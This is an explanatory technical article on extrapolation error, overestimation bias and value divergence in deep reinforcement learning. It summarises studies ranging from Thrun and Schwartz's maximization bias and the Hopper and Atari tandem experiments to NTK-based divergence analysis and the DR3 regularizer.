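# Extrapolation error and spurious high value at unvisited states in deep reinforcement learning

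## Value functions, bootstrapping and situations missing from the data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the value of a situation or action, which is how much reward will follow from it. Most interesting problems have too many situations to list in a table with a value for each. The network outputs a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, with no indication of which numbers are guesses. The error in its estimates for situations or actions that the training data do not cover is called extrapolation error.

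Such errors can go in either direction, but the agent favors the action with the highest predicted value, so estimates that are too high steer its behavior, while those that are too low mostly go unused. Researchers had described part of this problem by 1993, long before deep learning, and it has since appeared in simulated robots, Go programs and models that score a language model's reasoning.

### Rewards and values

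At each time step the agent observes a state, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a robot or the last few frames of a video game. It takes an action, receives a reward (a single number, often zero) and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in states. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

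The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A value function predicts this sum for an agent that starts in a given state and follows a given policy. If the function also takes the agent's first action as an input, its prediction is called a Q-value, written Q(s, a). An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can act well without planning ahead, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

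A value function in effect stores instrumental value, the value that something has because of what it leads to. Picking up a key may bring no reward itself, but if the key opens a door with a reward behind it, a well-trained network gives picking it up a high Q-value. The agent can then use that Q-value to choose the action without working out again what the key leads to. An inflated Q-value assigns instrumental value to an action that does not lead to the predicted reward. Whether such Q-values amount to goals is a separate question.

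### Training an estimate on a later estimate

One way to train a value network is to wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards and move the predictions toward the total. Q-learning, an algorithm that dates from 1989, does not wait. After a single step from state s to state s′ it moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Here r is the reward that the agent actually received. Q(s′, a′) is the network's current estimate for each possible next action, and the maximum expresses the assumption that the agent will go on to take whichever one is best. The factor γ discounts that estimate because it concerns rewards one step further off. So only r and s′ come from the environment, and the rest of the target is the network's own output. Training an estimate toward a target that contains a later estimate is known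 as bootstrapping. It lets news of a distant reward spread backward through the states that lead to it, and errors spread backward in the same way.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, applies this rule with a neural network that outputs one Q-value per action. For stability, it computes the targets with a target network, a copy of the main network whose weights it updates only occasionally. Finding the maximum by comparing Q-values one by one works when there are few enough actions, but not when actions vary continuously, as a robot's motor commands do. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that outputs an action. Training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values, so its output approximates the action with the maximum Q-value.

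Algorithms also differ in where their data come from. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that is currently collecting the data. An off-policy method learns about one policy from actions chosen by another, called the behavior policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whichever action the agent actually took. It can therefore learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (s, a, r, s′), many of them produced by earlier versions of the agent. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" learning, the dataset is fixed and the agent collects no new data during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already have records of what physicians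 did and what followed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares this situation to that of an econometrician, who also has to work from recorded choices and cannot change them.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that a network's estimates are noisy but right on average. Some of them will be too high and some too low, and a maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect for a simple case. If n actions all have the same true value, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

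ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the highest estimate averages 9/11, about 0.82, even though each estimate is unbiased. Near-ties between actions cause this overestimation. It vanishes when one action is so much better than the rest that the error ranges do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, than in games with only a few good moves.

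Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. Let every reward be zero, so that the true value of everything is 0, and let q stand for the average amount by which the estimates are already too high. The next round of targets takes the maximum over estimates that carry this inflation plus a new set of errors, and discounts the result:

new q = γ(q + 9/11)

At γ = 0.99, the process settles only when q = 81, so the network would predict a value of 81 in a world with no reward.

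The figure depends on the assumption that each round adds new errors to the inflation left by the last round. If errors entered only at the start and every later update were exact, each round would just discount the existing inflation.

| Rounds of bootstrapping | Average overestimate, fresh errors every round | Average overestimate, errors only at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.74 |
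| 100 | 51.4 | 0.30 |
| In the limit | 81 | 0 |

Real networks probably fall between the two columns. They never fit their targets exactly, so training keeps introducing new error. But the errors for similar actions tend to be similar, and if all ten actions had the same error, taking the maximum would add no bias. Thrun and Schwartz conceded that function approximation errors are generally not independent and that the consequences are hard to quantify. The 81 is best read as a worst case that shows the mechanism.

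The bias can arise even when the errors are not independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), regardless of how the errors depend on one another. For ten actions and a mean squared error of one third, as in the example above, this bound is about 0.19.

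"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" showed that overestimation can occur without random noise. The experiment fitted a polynomial curve for each of ten actions with identical true values, using exact values at a sample of states and leaving out a different pair of neighboring states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every supplied point but strayed further from the true value between them, which made the overestimation worse. This matters for deep learning because neural networks are very flexible. It also links the bias to missing data, since the curves went wrong where an action had no sample.

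Experiments support the theory. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth a reward of 1, and with one type of network the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on Atari 2600 games, a standard benchmark in which an agent learns to play from the pixels on the screen. They compared DQN's estimates with the discounted rewards that its best policies collected. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended up consistently too high. The overestimates were extreme in two of those games, and scores fell as the overestimation set in. The harm came from overestimation that differed between states or actions, since a uniform overestimate would have left the ranking of the actions unchanged.

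Actor-critic methods also overestimate values, even though they take no explicit maximum. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved under mild assumptions that training an actor to maximize an imperfect critic's estimates inflates those estimates. They also measured clear overestimation on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simple robot bodies such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They pointed to a feedback loop in which a bad critic assigns a high value to a bad action, the actor moves toward that action, and the next round of targets relies on it.

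The usual remedy is to train two value functions on separate experience, as van Hasselt proposed in *Double Q-learning* (2010). One chooses the next action and the other estimates its value. A chance error that raises an action's estimate in one function is unlikely to raise it in the other. In the ten-action example, the average falls from 0.82 to 0, although the method can underestimate when the actions differ in true value. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, chooses with the current network and evaluates with the target network. Because the target network is an older copy of the current one, this removes only part of the bias, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes. Fujimoto and colleagues found that in actor-critic training the two networks are too similar to help much. Their method, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the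 target. With independent errors, this would bring the ten-action average to about −0.015, slightly too low. They accept this underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error spreads little. However, the critics share a replay buffer, and where it holds no relevant data they can both overestimate at the same time.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

Noise like that in the ten-action example shrinks as data accumulate, but further training on the same data cannot test the estimate for an action that never occurs in them. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of unseen state-action pairs. They traced it to absent data, to recorded transitions that misrepresent how the environment behaves, and to a mismatch between the dataset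 and the current policy. They stress that the error need not be positive. However, maximizing over actions selects overestimated values, so the error is positive in effect.

A dataset of a robot walking with moderate motor commands might include a state s′, in which the robot is upright with one foot forward, but record only what happened after a moderate command there, not a violent one. The Q-learning target for the preceding step still takes the maximum over all actions in s′, including the violent command. If the network wrongly gives that command the highest value, say 500, the discounted 500 goes into the target for the preceding action, which is in the dataset. Further updates carry the error back to earlier states, so the value estimates for recorded behavior become wrong because of an action that was never tried in s′.

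An actor worsens this error because it is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Levine and colleagues note that a policy that can produce unfamiliar actions with erroneously large Q-values will learn to do so. If such an action were a violent push, an agent still interacting with its environment would try it, fall over, and record a transition that lowers the estimate. Offline learning collects no new transitions, so the estimate is never corrected this way.

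Unlike unseen actions, unseen states never enter a Q-learning target, because every s′ in a target is recorded in the dataset. They therefore cannot corrupt the targets. Levine and colleagues conclude that, for the standard methods, a shift in the states affects performance when the agent acts but does not affect training. Because no target constrains the value of an unseen state, that value is whatever the weights produce after training on other states, including any inflation caused by unseen actions.

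Most of the offline literature is about unseen actions, because they can ruin the value function before the agent has taken a step. Much of that work reports results on *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark suite of recorded behavior in locomotion, manipulation and navigation tasks, including the MuJoCo robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The dataset labels indicate who produced the behavior. "Medium-expert" means equal parts expert demonstrations and suboptimal data, according to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026). *Minari* (2026), a public library of recorded behavior, still lists 31 D4RL datasets, along with 57 Atari datasets.

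The damage that unseen states can do is clearest in imitation learning, which uses no value function. Levine and colleagues restate a result for a policy that learns from a dataset giving the correct action for every recorded state. If the policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes over a task of H steps grows with H²ε. If the policy can instead collect the states it reaches itself and learn the correct actions there, the bound grows only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, these terms are 10 and 0.1. The first bound is larger because one mistake can carry the agent into a state that the data do not cover, where the error rate ε no longer applies, and the agent may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

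## Two agents learning from the same data: the Hopper and Atari experiments

An agent may learn badly from a fixed dataset because the data are poor. To test this, researchers train two agents with the same algorithm on the same data, but let only one of them choose the actions. If the agent that acts learns the task and the other does not, the data alone cannot explain the failure. Fujimoto and colleagues ran this comparison in the 2019 paper that introduced the term extrapolation error, and found a large gap in performance between the two agents.

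### Three datasets for a one-legged robot

The experiments ran DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, the one-legged MuJoCo robot. One DDPG agent generated the data. A second agent, with its own random initial weights, learned from those data. It acted only in test episodes, which were not added to the dataset.

In the "final buffer" experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions so the data would cover a wide range of states and actions. The second agent then learned from all million transitions. In the "concurrent" experiment, the agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing buffer, which the first agent filled using the usual, smaller amount of noise. In the "imitation" experiment, a fully trained agent recorded a million transitions of expert behavior.

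The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. In the concurrent experiment, the gap appeared in every trial, even though the agents differed only in their initial weights and in which one acted in the environment.

Fujimoto and colleagues also compared the second agent's value estimates with true values. To get the true values, they took 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran the agent's current policy from each one until the episode ended, and added up the discounted rewards. The estimates were highly unstable in the final-buffer experiment and diverged in the other two. The first agent's estimates in the concurrent experiment stayed stable.

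With expert data, the second agent soon began to take actions unlike the expert's. Its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contain few bad actions, so training on them does little to lower a high value estimate for a bad action.

Even the broad data of the final buffer were not enough for Hopper, but broad coverage can be enough in smaller problems. DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions.

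### Where the error comes from

For problems small enough to store every value in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error exactly. Let Q(s, a) be the true value of an action under some policy, and Q̂(s, a) the value that the dataset implies for the same policy. The error is ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), so an overestimate makes it negative. It satisfies

ε(s, a) = Σ (p − p̂)(r + γQ̂(s′, a′)) + γ Σ p ε(s′, a′)

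The sums run over the possible next states s′. Here p is the true probability of reaching s′, p̂ is its frequency in the dataset, and a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. The sum with p − p̂ is the error from wrong transition probabilities, and the other sum carries back the errors of later states. If the dataset's frequencies match the true probabilities everywhere the policy goes, the error is zero.

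In deep reinforcement learning, extrapolation error has been traced to three causes. One is absent data, as when a walking robot has never tried a violent motor command.

The error they call model bias arises when outcomes are partly random. Suppose a jump fails one time in ten and the dataset contains three attempts. There is about a 73% chance that all three succeeded, in which case training values the jump as if it never failed. Model bias should matter little in Hopper, because the simulation is deterministic, so a single recorded transition shows what an action leads to.

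Training mismatch can occur even when the dataset contains the relevant transitions. Training usually gives every recorded transition equal weight, so the network fits best where the data are dense. If only 1% of the data come from states the new policy will visit constantly, large errors there barely affect the training loss. Giving those transitions more weight can help, but only if the dataset contains some.

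These causes are no more likely to produce overestimates than underestimates. The upward bias comes from choosing the highest estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this bias can even help an agent that collects its own data, by leading it to explore unfamiliar actions.

### Active and passive agents on Atari games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the concurrent experiment into a method for separating causes. They based it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two kittens received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only that kitten learned to see properly. In the "tandem" version, an active agent plays and learns, while a passive agent learns from the same batches of transitions in the same order. Both are Double DQN agents, with different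 random initial weights.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn what the active agent learned. The same happened on simple control tasks, on miniature Atari-like games, and with a larger agent that has memory.

The two networks tended to give similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, and less similar values to the others. After 100 million steps, their highest-rated actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Two agents choosing at random would differ 75% of the time with four actions to choose from, and 94% of the time with 18, the most that any Atari game offers. Some disagreements are harmless because, as in Pong, the choice of action often has no lasting consequence.

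In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some of its Q-values, and the overestimation grew during training. Poor performance was more widespread, which suggests that large overestimates don't fully explain it. Ostrovski and colleagues then tested three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data and the neural network. They ran most of these tests on Pong and Breakout, which standard agents largely solve, and on the harder games Seaquest and Space Invaders.

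### Giving both agents the same targets

The passive agent's targets are computed with two networks, one that chooses the next action and one that evaluates it. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced these with the active agent's networks, first one at a time and then both together.

| Agent whose network chooses the next action | Agent whose network evaluates it | Passive agent's Q-values, compared with the active agent's |
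|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | No longer too high |
| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | No longer too high |

When the targets come entirely from the active agent's networks, both agents train on the same transitions and targets. The active agent learns to play well. The passive agent no longer overestimates values relative to the active agent, but its scores improve only slightly, and it still fails to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

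Bootstrapping inflated the values, but most of the performance gap remained after the inflation had gone. This undermines a simple account of offline failure, in which performance collapses because the agent pursues values that bootstrapping has inflated. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

However, the result does not show that overestimation is harmless, because a comparison of overall value levels can miss errors in the ranking of actions. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10, appears thousands of times in the training data, and is estimated correctly. A rarely tried action is worth 6, but the network estimates its value at 10.5. If the network underestimates a few other rare actions, its average estimate may be correct or even too low, and the agent will still pick the wrong action.

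### Starting from identical weights

The tandem agents start with different weights, so small initial differences might have grown during training. To rule this out, Ostrovski and colleagues used a "forked tandem", in which they trained one agent normally for part of its training budget and then copied it. The original stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy was therefore already a competent player, and its data came from the same policy it started with.

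Although the copy already had the skill when passive training began, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on the frozen contents of the replay buffer, which came from many successive versions of the agent, the collapse was slower but otherwise similar.

Q-learning's maximum might still be the cause, so they trained the copy with methods that only estimate the value of the existing policy. SARSA bootstraps from the next action actually taken, so its targets contain no maximum. Monte Carlo regression uses no bootstrapping, and instead trains the network by ordinary supervised learning to predict the discounted sum of rewards that followed each recorded action.

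The regression's prediction error on the recorded play became small, but when the agent chose actions by their predicted values, its performance collapsed as completely as before. When the copy started from fresh random weights, it never played better than chance. The network's predictions were accurate for the usual actions and badly wrong for rare ones, some of which it overestimated.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an example of this failure small enough to work out by hand. It has two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action A in state 1. The best policy is to take A in state 1, which leads to state 2, and then B in state 2, which leads back to state 1. A dataset of this behavior needs only two transitions.

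Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value from the recorded states where the action occurred, with more weight on similar states. Here each action occurs in only one state, so the method gives it the same value everywhere. At γ = 0.99, A gets about 50.3 and B about 49.7. Both values are correct for the recorded transitions. But A also gets 50.3 in state 2, where it earns nothing, so the agent chooses A there too and keeps choosing it.

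A later replication suggests that bootstrapping matters somewhat more than the original results implied. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeats both the tandem and the forked tandem on Atari games, and the passive agents again do much worse. After the fork, however, agents that learn from Monte Carlo returns decline less than Q-learning agents in most games. So do agents that use behavior value estimation, which estimates the value of the recorded behavior without taking a maximum. Removing the maximum therefore reduces the decline, but the agents still get worse.

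### Which actions the data contain

If the passive agent does worse because some actions are rare in the data, recording more of them should help. Atari agents usually explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action the rest of the time. Ostrovski and colleagues found that raising the active agent's ε brought the passive agent's performance closer to the active agent's, while lowering it widened the gap. They also tried "sticky actions", where the agent's previous action is sometimes repeated in place of the one it chose. This makes the game less predictable but should not add new actions to the data, and it had no substantial effect on the gap.

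Giving the passive agent a larger replay buffer helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. This seems to conflict with *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019), which reports good results with ordinary offline algorithms. The offline agents learned from every transition in the full training runs of DQN agents on 60 Atari games. Each run contained 50 million transitions, while the standard replay buffer holds one million. The offline agents trained for five times as many updates as the online DQN, and nothing forced them to stay close to the recorded behavior.

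| Offline algorithm | Games (of 60) in which it beat the fully trained online DQN |
|---|---|
| Original DQN | 17 |
| DQN with Adam, a newer optimizer | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of returns | 45 |
| REM, which trains random mixtures of many Q-value estimates | 49 |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the success of offline training to the size and diversity of the dataset and the choice of algorithm. Their results show that offline training can succeed without special safeguards. But most of their comparisons are between an improved algorithm trained offline and an older agent trained online. Only the original DQN is compared with its own online version, and the offline agent won just 17 games, with a median score of about 83% of the online agent's. This fits the tandem results, in which Adam improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

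Letting the passive agent play a little also adds missing actions. In a version of the tandem where each agent filled its own buffer, Ostrovski and colleagues mixed the passive agent's data into its training batches. A share of 10% to 20% reduced the gap substantially, and an equal mixture eliminated it.

A small share of self-generated data is not always enough. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. The passive agent played 10% of the episodes and the active agent played the rest, and both learned from the same batches, drawn from one shared buffer. The passive agent still performed significantly worse. Because both had identical data, the gap must come from how much of the data each agent generated itself and how poorly the passive agent learned from the rest, not from how widely the data cover the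 game.

Wide coverage probably helps as well. Lin and colleagues also trained groups of ten different agents that shared their data, so each agent again generated only a tenth of what it learned from. These agents individually did better than the passive agent in the 10% test. Lin and colleagues infer that the greater variety in the data likely helped, but they did not test this directly.

### How the network generalizes

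The passive agent got worse when Ostrovski and colleagues gave it more updates on the same data, so too little training does not explain its poor performance. Network size does not explain it either, since the active agent succeeded with the same architecture.

The passive agent did much better when it learned to copy all of the active network's outputs, which gave it a target value for every action in each recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. The gap between the two agents shrank greatly and closed entirely in some games. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the values that ordinary training leaves unconstrained.

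How the network fills in those values depends on its architecture. On simple control tasks, the gap between active and passive agents tended to be smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a wide network is less likely to treat rare actions like common ones, and that a deep network may be biased toward overly simple solutions.

In another experiment, the passive agent used the first layers of the active agent's five-layer network and trained only the remaining ones. The more layers the agents shared, the better the passive agent played. When it trained only the last layer, it matched the active agent. A network's early layers determine which situations it treats as similar, so a passive agent that shares them has fewer ways to generalize wrongly.

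Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from these results that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. A strong reading of that claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, in which several agents performed well after long training on a fixed dataset. The size and variety of data needed for this probably depend on the task.

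### World models and unfamiliar states

The tandem effect also appears in agents that learn to predict their environment. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied DreamerV3 on 31 robotics and game tasks. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts future states and rewards, then trains the actor and critic on sequences the world model generates. Passive agents again tended to perform worse than active ones. In the tasks where Chen and colleagues examined the critic, the passive agents overestimated values even when their actual rewards were low.

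Overestimation did not always lead to poor performance. In one task, making a four-legged robot run, a passive agent with inflated values seemed little affected. The world model also did not account for the whole gap between passive and active agents. When Chen and colleagues gave a passive agent the active agent's world model at every training step, it still performed worse, though in some tasks only slightly.

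Chen and colleagues also report a single run in which the passive agent's initial weights differed only slightly from the active agent's, yet the two ended up performing very differently. Training on the same data therefore does not guarantee that similar agents stay similar. Once their policies differ, the passive agent reaches states that the active agent never recorded.

Such states may now limit offline agents more than inflated values do. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) let trained offline agents continue learning from new experience on six D4RL tasks and measured how far each agent's actions were from those of an expert policy. In many tasks, the agent's actions improved only in the states that it reached itself and barely changed in states from the original dataset or in held-out states of the same kind.

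This is consistent with the Hopper results, because the agents used a newer learning method that keeps unseen actions out of the training targets. With that source of error controlled, the remaining problems were mostly poor choices in unfamiliar states.

Even there, the value estimates contained useful information. Park and colleagues adjusted each action during testing in the direction that raised its estimated Q-value, without training the value network further. This improved the agents' scores in many tasks, whereas it should have made them worse if the estimates had been mostly spurious.

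## How value estimates grow without limit: studies of divergence in neural networks

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates inflates values only up to a limit. In the earlier example with ten worthless actions, discounting stopped the inflation at 81. The critics that learned from recorded Hopper data had no such limit, and their estimates diverged in two of the three experiments. If no reward exceeds 1, no true Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, but a diverging network's estimates can pass a million.

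Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this growth in value estimates to the way neural networks generalize. The network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so raising Q for a recorded state-action pair also changes Q elsewhere. This can change the target, which depends on Q for the next state and its highest-rated action. If an update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, the gap widens and the next update is larger. They call this feedback self-excitation.

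### How an update spreads through the network

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. For two inputs x and x′ it is

k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′)

where ∇Q(x) lists how much Q(x) would change with a small change in each weight. If both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, the kernel is large and the outputs rise and fall together. If the kernel is zero, training on x leaves Q(x′) unchanged.

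Let x be a recorded pair, let x\* be the next state with its highest-rated action, and let u = Q(x) − (r + γQ(x\*)) be the gap between estimate and target. A small training step with learning rate η changes Q(x) by −ηk(x, x)u and Q(x\*) by −ηk(x\*, x)u. The new gap is therefore

u + η(γk(x\*, x) − k(x, x))u

which is wider than the old one whenever γk(x\*, x) is larger than k(x, x).

Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and k(x\*, x) = 1.2, so an update that raises Q(x) by 1 raises Q(x\*) by 1.2. At γ = 0.99, the target rises by 1.188, and the gap between the target and Q(x) grows by 0.188. At γ = 0.8, the target rises by 0.96, and the gap shrinks by 0.04. The gap stays constant at γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

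A shrinking gap between an estimate and its target does not guarantee a correct value. In the stable case, with γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 and both estimates starting at 0, the estimate equals its target only when Q(x) = 25 and Q(x\*) = 30, because 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25. If no reward exceeds 1, the true value is at most 5, so training has converged to a value at least five times too high.

In a full dataset, each update can affect every other estimate, so the kernel values form matrices. G(X, X) holds the values between recorded pairs, and G(X\*, X) holds those between the pairs in the targets and the recorded pairs. A training step changes the list of gaps from u to (I + ηA)u, where I is the identity matrix and

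A = γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X)

Each eigenvalue of A gives the rate at which one combination of gaps grows or shrinks. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, its combination grows with every step and the estimates diverge. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

The matrix also explains the "deadly triad", the long-standing observation that value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Without function approximation, as when values are stored in a table, an update to x does not affect x\*, so the term with G(X\*, X) is zero. The term is also zero without bootstrapping, because the targets no longer contain the network's output. If the data come from a policy close to the current one, X\* is almost the same as X, and A is roughly −(1 − γ)G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues.

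### Predicting when training will collapse

To test the measure, Yue and colleagues trained critics on D4RL tasks with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that uses clipped double Q-learning. Larger discounts produced larger eigenvalues, and the runs with positive eigenvalues were the ones whose value estimates exceeded a million. Within a run, the eigenvalue rose sharply at the same time as the estimates.

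The theory also predicts how fast the estimates grow. The critics are ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In such a network with three layers, multiplying every weight by 5 multiplies the output by about 125 and the kernel by about 625. The weights must grow for the estimates to grow, and this increases the kernel, so each update has a bigger effect than the last. With two layers and plain gradient descent, each doubling of the estimates takes half as long as the previous one, so the estimates become infinite after a finite number of steps.

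Yue and colleagues checked this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane and never receives a reward, so every true Q-value is 0. The network learned from 100 random state-action pairs. According to the theory, the inverse of the estimates' size should fall linearly to zero. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, which is when the network's outputs and weights stopped being valid numbers.

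Most deep reinforcement learning uses Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. During divergence, this limits each weight to a roughly constant change per step, so the estimates diverge less abruptly. The theory predicts that the norm (overall size) of the weights grows linearly with the number of steps t, and that the estimates of a network with L layers grow as t to the power L. The D4RL runs matched both predictions. Their critics had three layers, so the estimates grew cubically, rising about a thousandfold when the number of steps increased tenfold.

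These predictions assume that the learning rate is very small and that training has reached a stage where the highest-rated actions no longer change and the kernel changes only in scale. Yue and colleagues observed this stage in their D4RL experiments but could not fully explain why it arises. They also used an exact copy of the current network to compute targets, whereas most actor-critic algorithms use a slowly moving average of past networks, which makes divergence less likely. The theory does not cover agents that collect new data, because new transitions disturb the kernel.

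In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that such analyses neglect how the optimizer works. Adam uses momentum, which carries over part of its earlier steps, so the next gap depends on both the current gap and the one before it. They derive an exact stability condition for this process from a matrix much like A, with the kernel weighted by Adam's scaling. The condition correctly separated a stable run on a walking task from a run on a simulated-hand task in which the critic's error exploded. Their modified optimizer keeps the network's weight matrices closer to orthogonal, which limits how much they amplify errors. It improved the scores of several offline algorithms.

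However, this analysis also treats the kernel and the highest-rated actions as fixed. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) makes the broader point that kernel theory normally makes assumptions that are inconsistent with common reinforcement-learning practice. The evidence is strongest for critics that lack the usual safeguards and have already begun to diverge. Self-excitation also does not explain most of the gap in the tandem experiments, where passive agents still played badly after the overestimation had gone.

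### Features that deteriorate while average values stay flat

A value network can also deteriorate without its estimates exploding. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied a network's features φ(s, a), which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. The network computes Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of these features. To see whether consecutive state-action pairs were becoming hard to tell apart, they tracked the dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′), which is large when the two feature vectors point in similar directions or have large magnitudes.

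One study trained networks on 1% of DQN's replay data from two Atari games, using four methods that differ mainly in what goes into the target.

| Method | Next action used in the target | Feature dot products during training |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on observed returns | None | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | The recorded next action | Low and stable |
| TD-learning | An action drawn from the behavior policy | Rising |
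| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimated value | Rising |

While the dot products rose, the average Q-values settled at a fairly steady level, so monitoring only the average would not have revealed the problem. TD-learning still eventually became unstable and produced incorrect values. Kumar and colleagues call the rise in dot products feature co-adaptation.

SARSA and TD-learning are useful to compare because both bootstrap and both estimate the value of the behavior policy. But TD-learning can use an action that the behavior policy might have taken in that state but did not. Such an action is out-of-sample, because it is absent from the dataset, but not out-of-distribution, because the behavior policy could have chosen it. Missing data can therefore cause trouble even when the agent considers only actions that the behavior policy might take.

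To explain the difference, Kumar and colleagues turned to implicit regularization. A large network can fit the same targets with many different settings of its weights, and the noise in gradient descent favors some of them. In supervised learning it tends to favor settings with small gradients, which often generalize well. With bootstrapping, and under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they show that it favors settings that make this sum small:

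Σ [‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)]

The squared term also occurs in supervised learning. The other term comes from bootstrapping, and it makes the sum smaller when the gradients of consecutive pairs are large and aligned. In SARSA, the next pair is also a recorded pair, so its gradient appears in a squared term that keeps it small. A pair with an unseen action appears only in the bootstrapping term, so its gradient can grow. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient is the feature vector, so the formula predicts that the dot products between the feature vectors of consecutive pairs will rise.

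Kumar and colleagues prove that high dot products can prevent convergence. When the features stay fixed and only the last layer trains, training does not converge if the sum of φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) over the dataset is at least 1/γ times the sum of φ(s, a) · φ(s, a). This condition closely matches the one in the one-sample example, except that the kernel covers only the last layer and is summed over the dataset.

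They also started training from a network that already played well and had low dot products. Its performance dropped immediately and the dot products rose, even though the training error stayed small. The same happened with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which already lowers the values of out-of-distribution actions, so those actions alone are unlikely to explain the decline.

Their remedy, an explicit regularizer called DR3, adds the sum of the dot products to the training loss to keep them low. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the replay data, it raised REM's normalized score, averaged over training, from 25.9 to 60.2, and CQL's from 78.1 to 105.7. It also helped in AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. After three million training steps, CQL's score in one medium-sized maze was 16 without the regularizer and 71 with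 it. On Atari, performance still declined from its peak as training continued, though less than without DR3.

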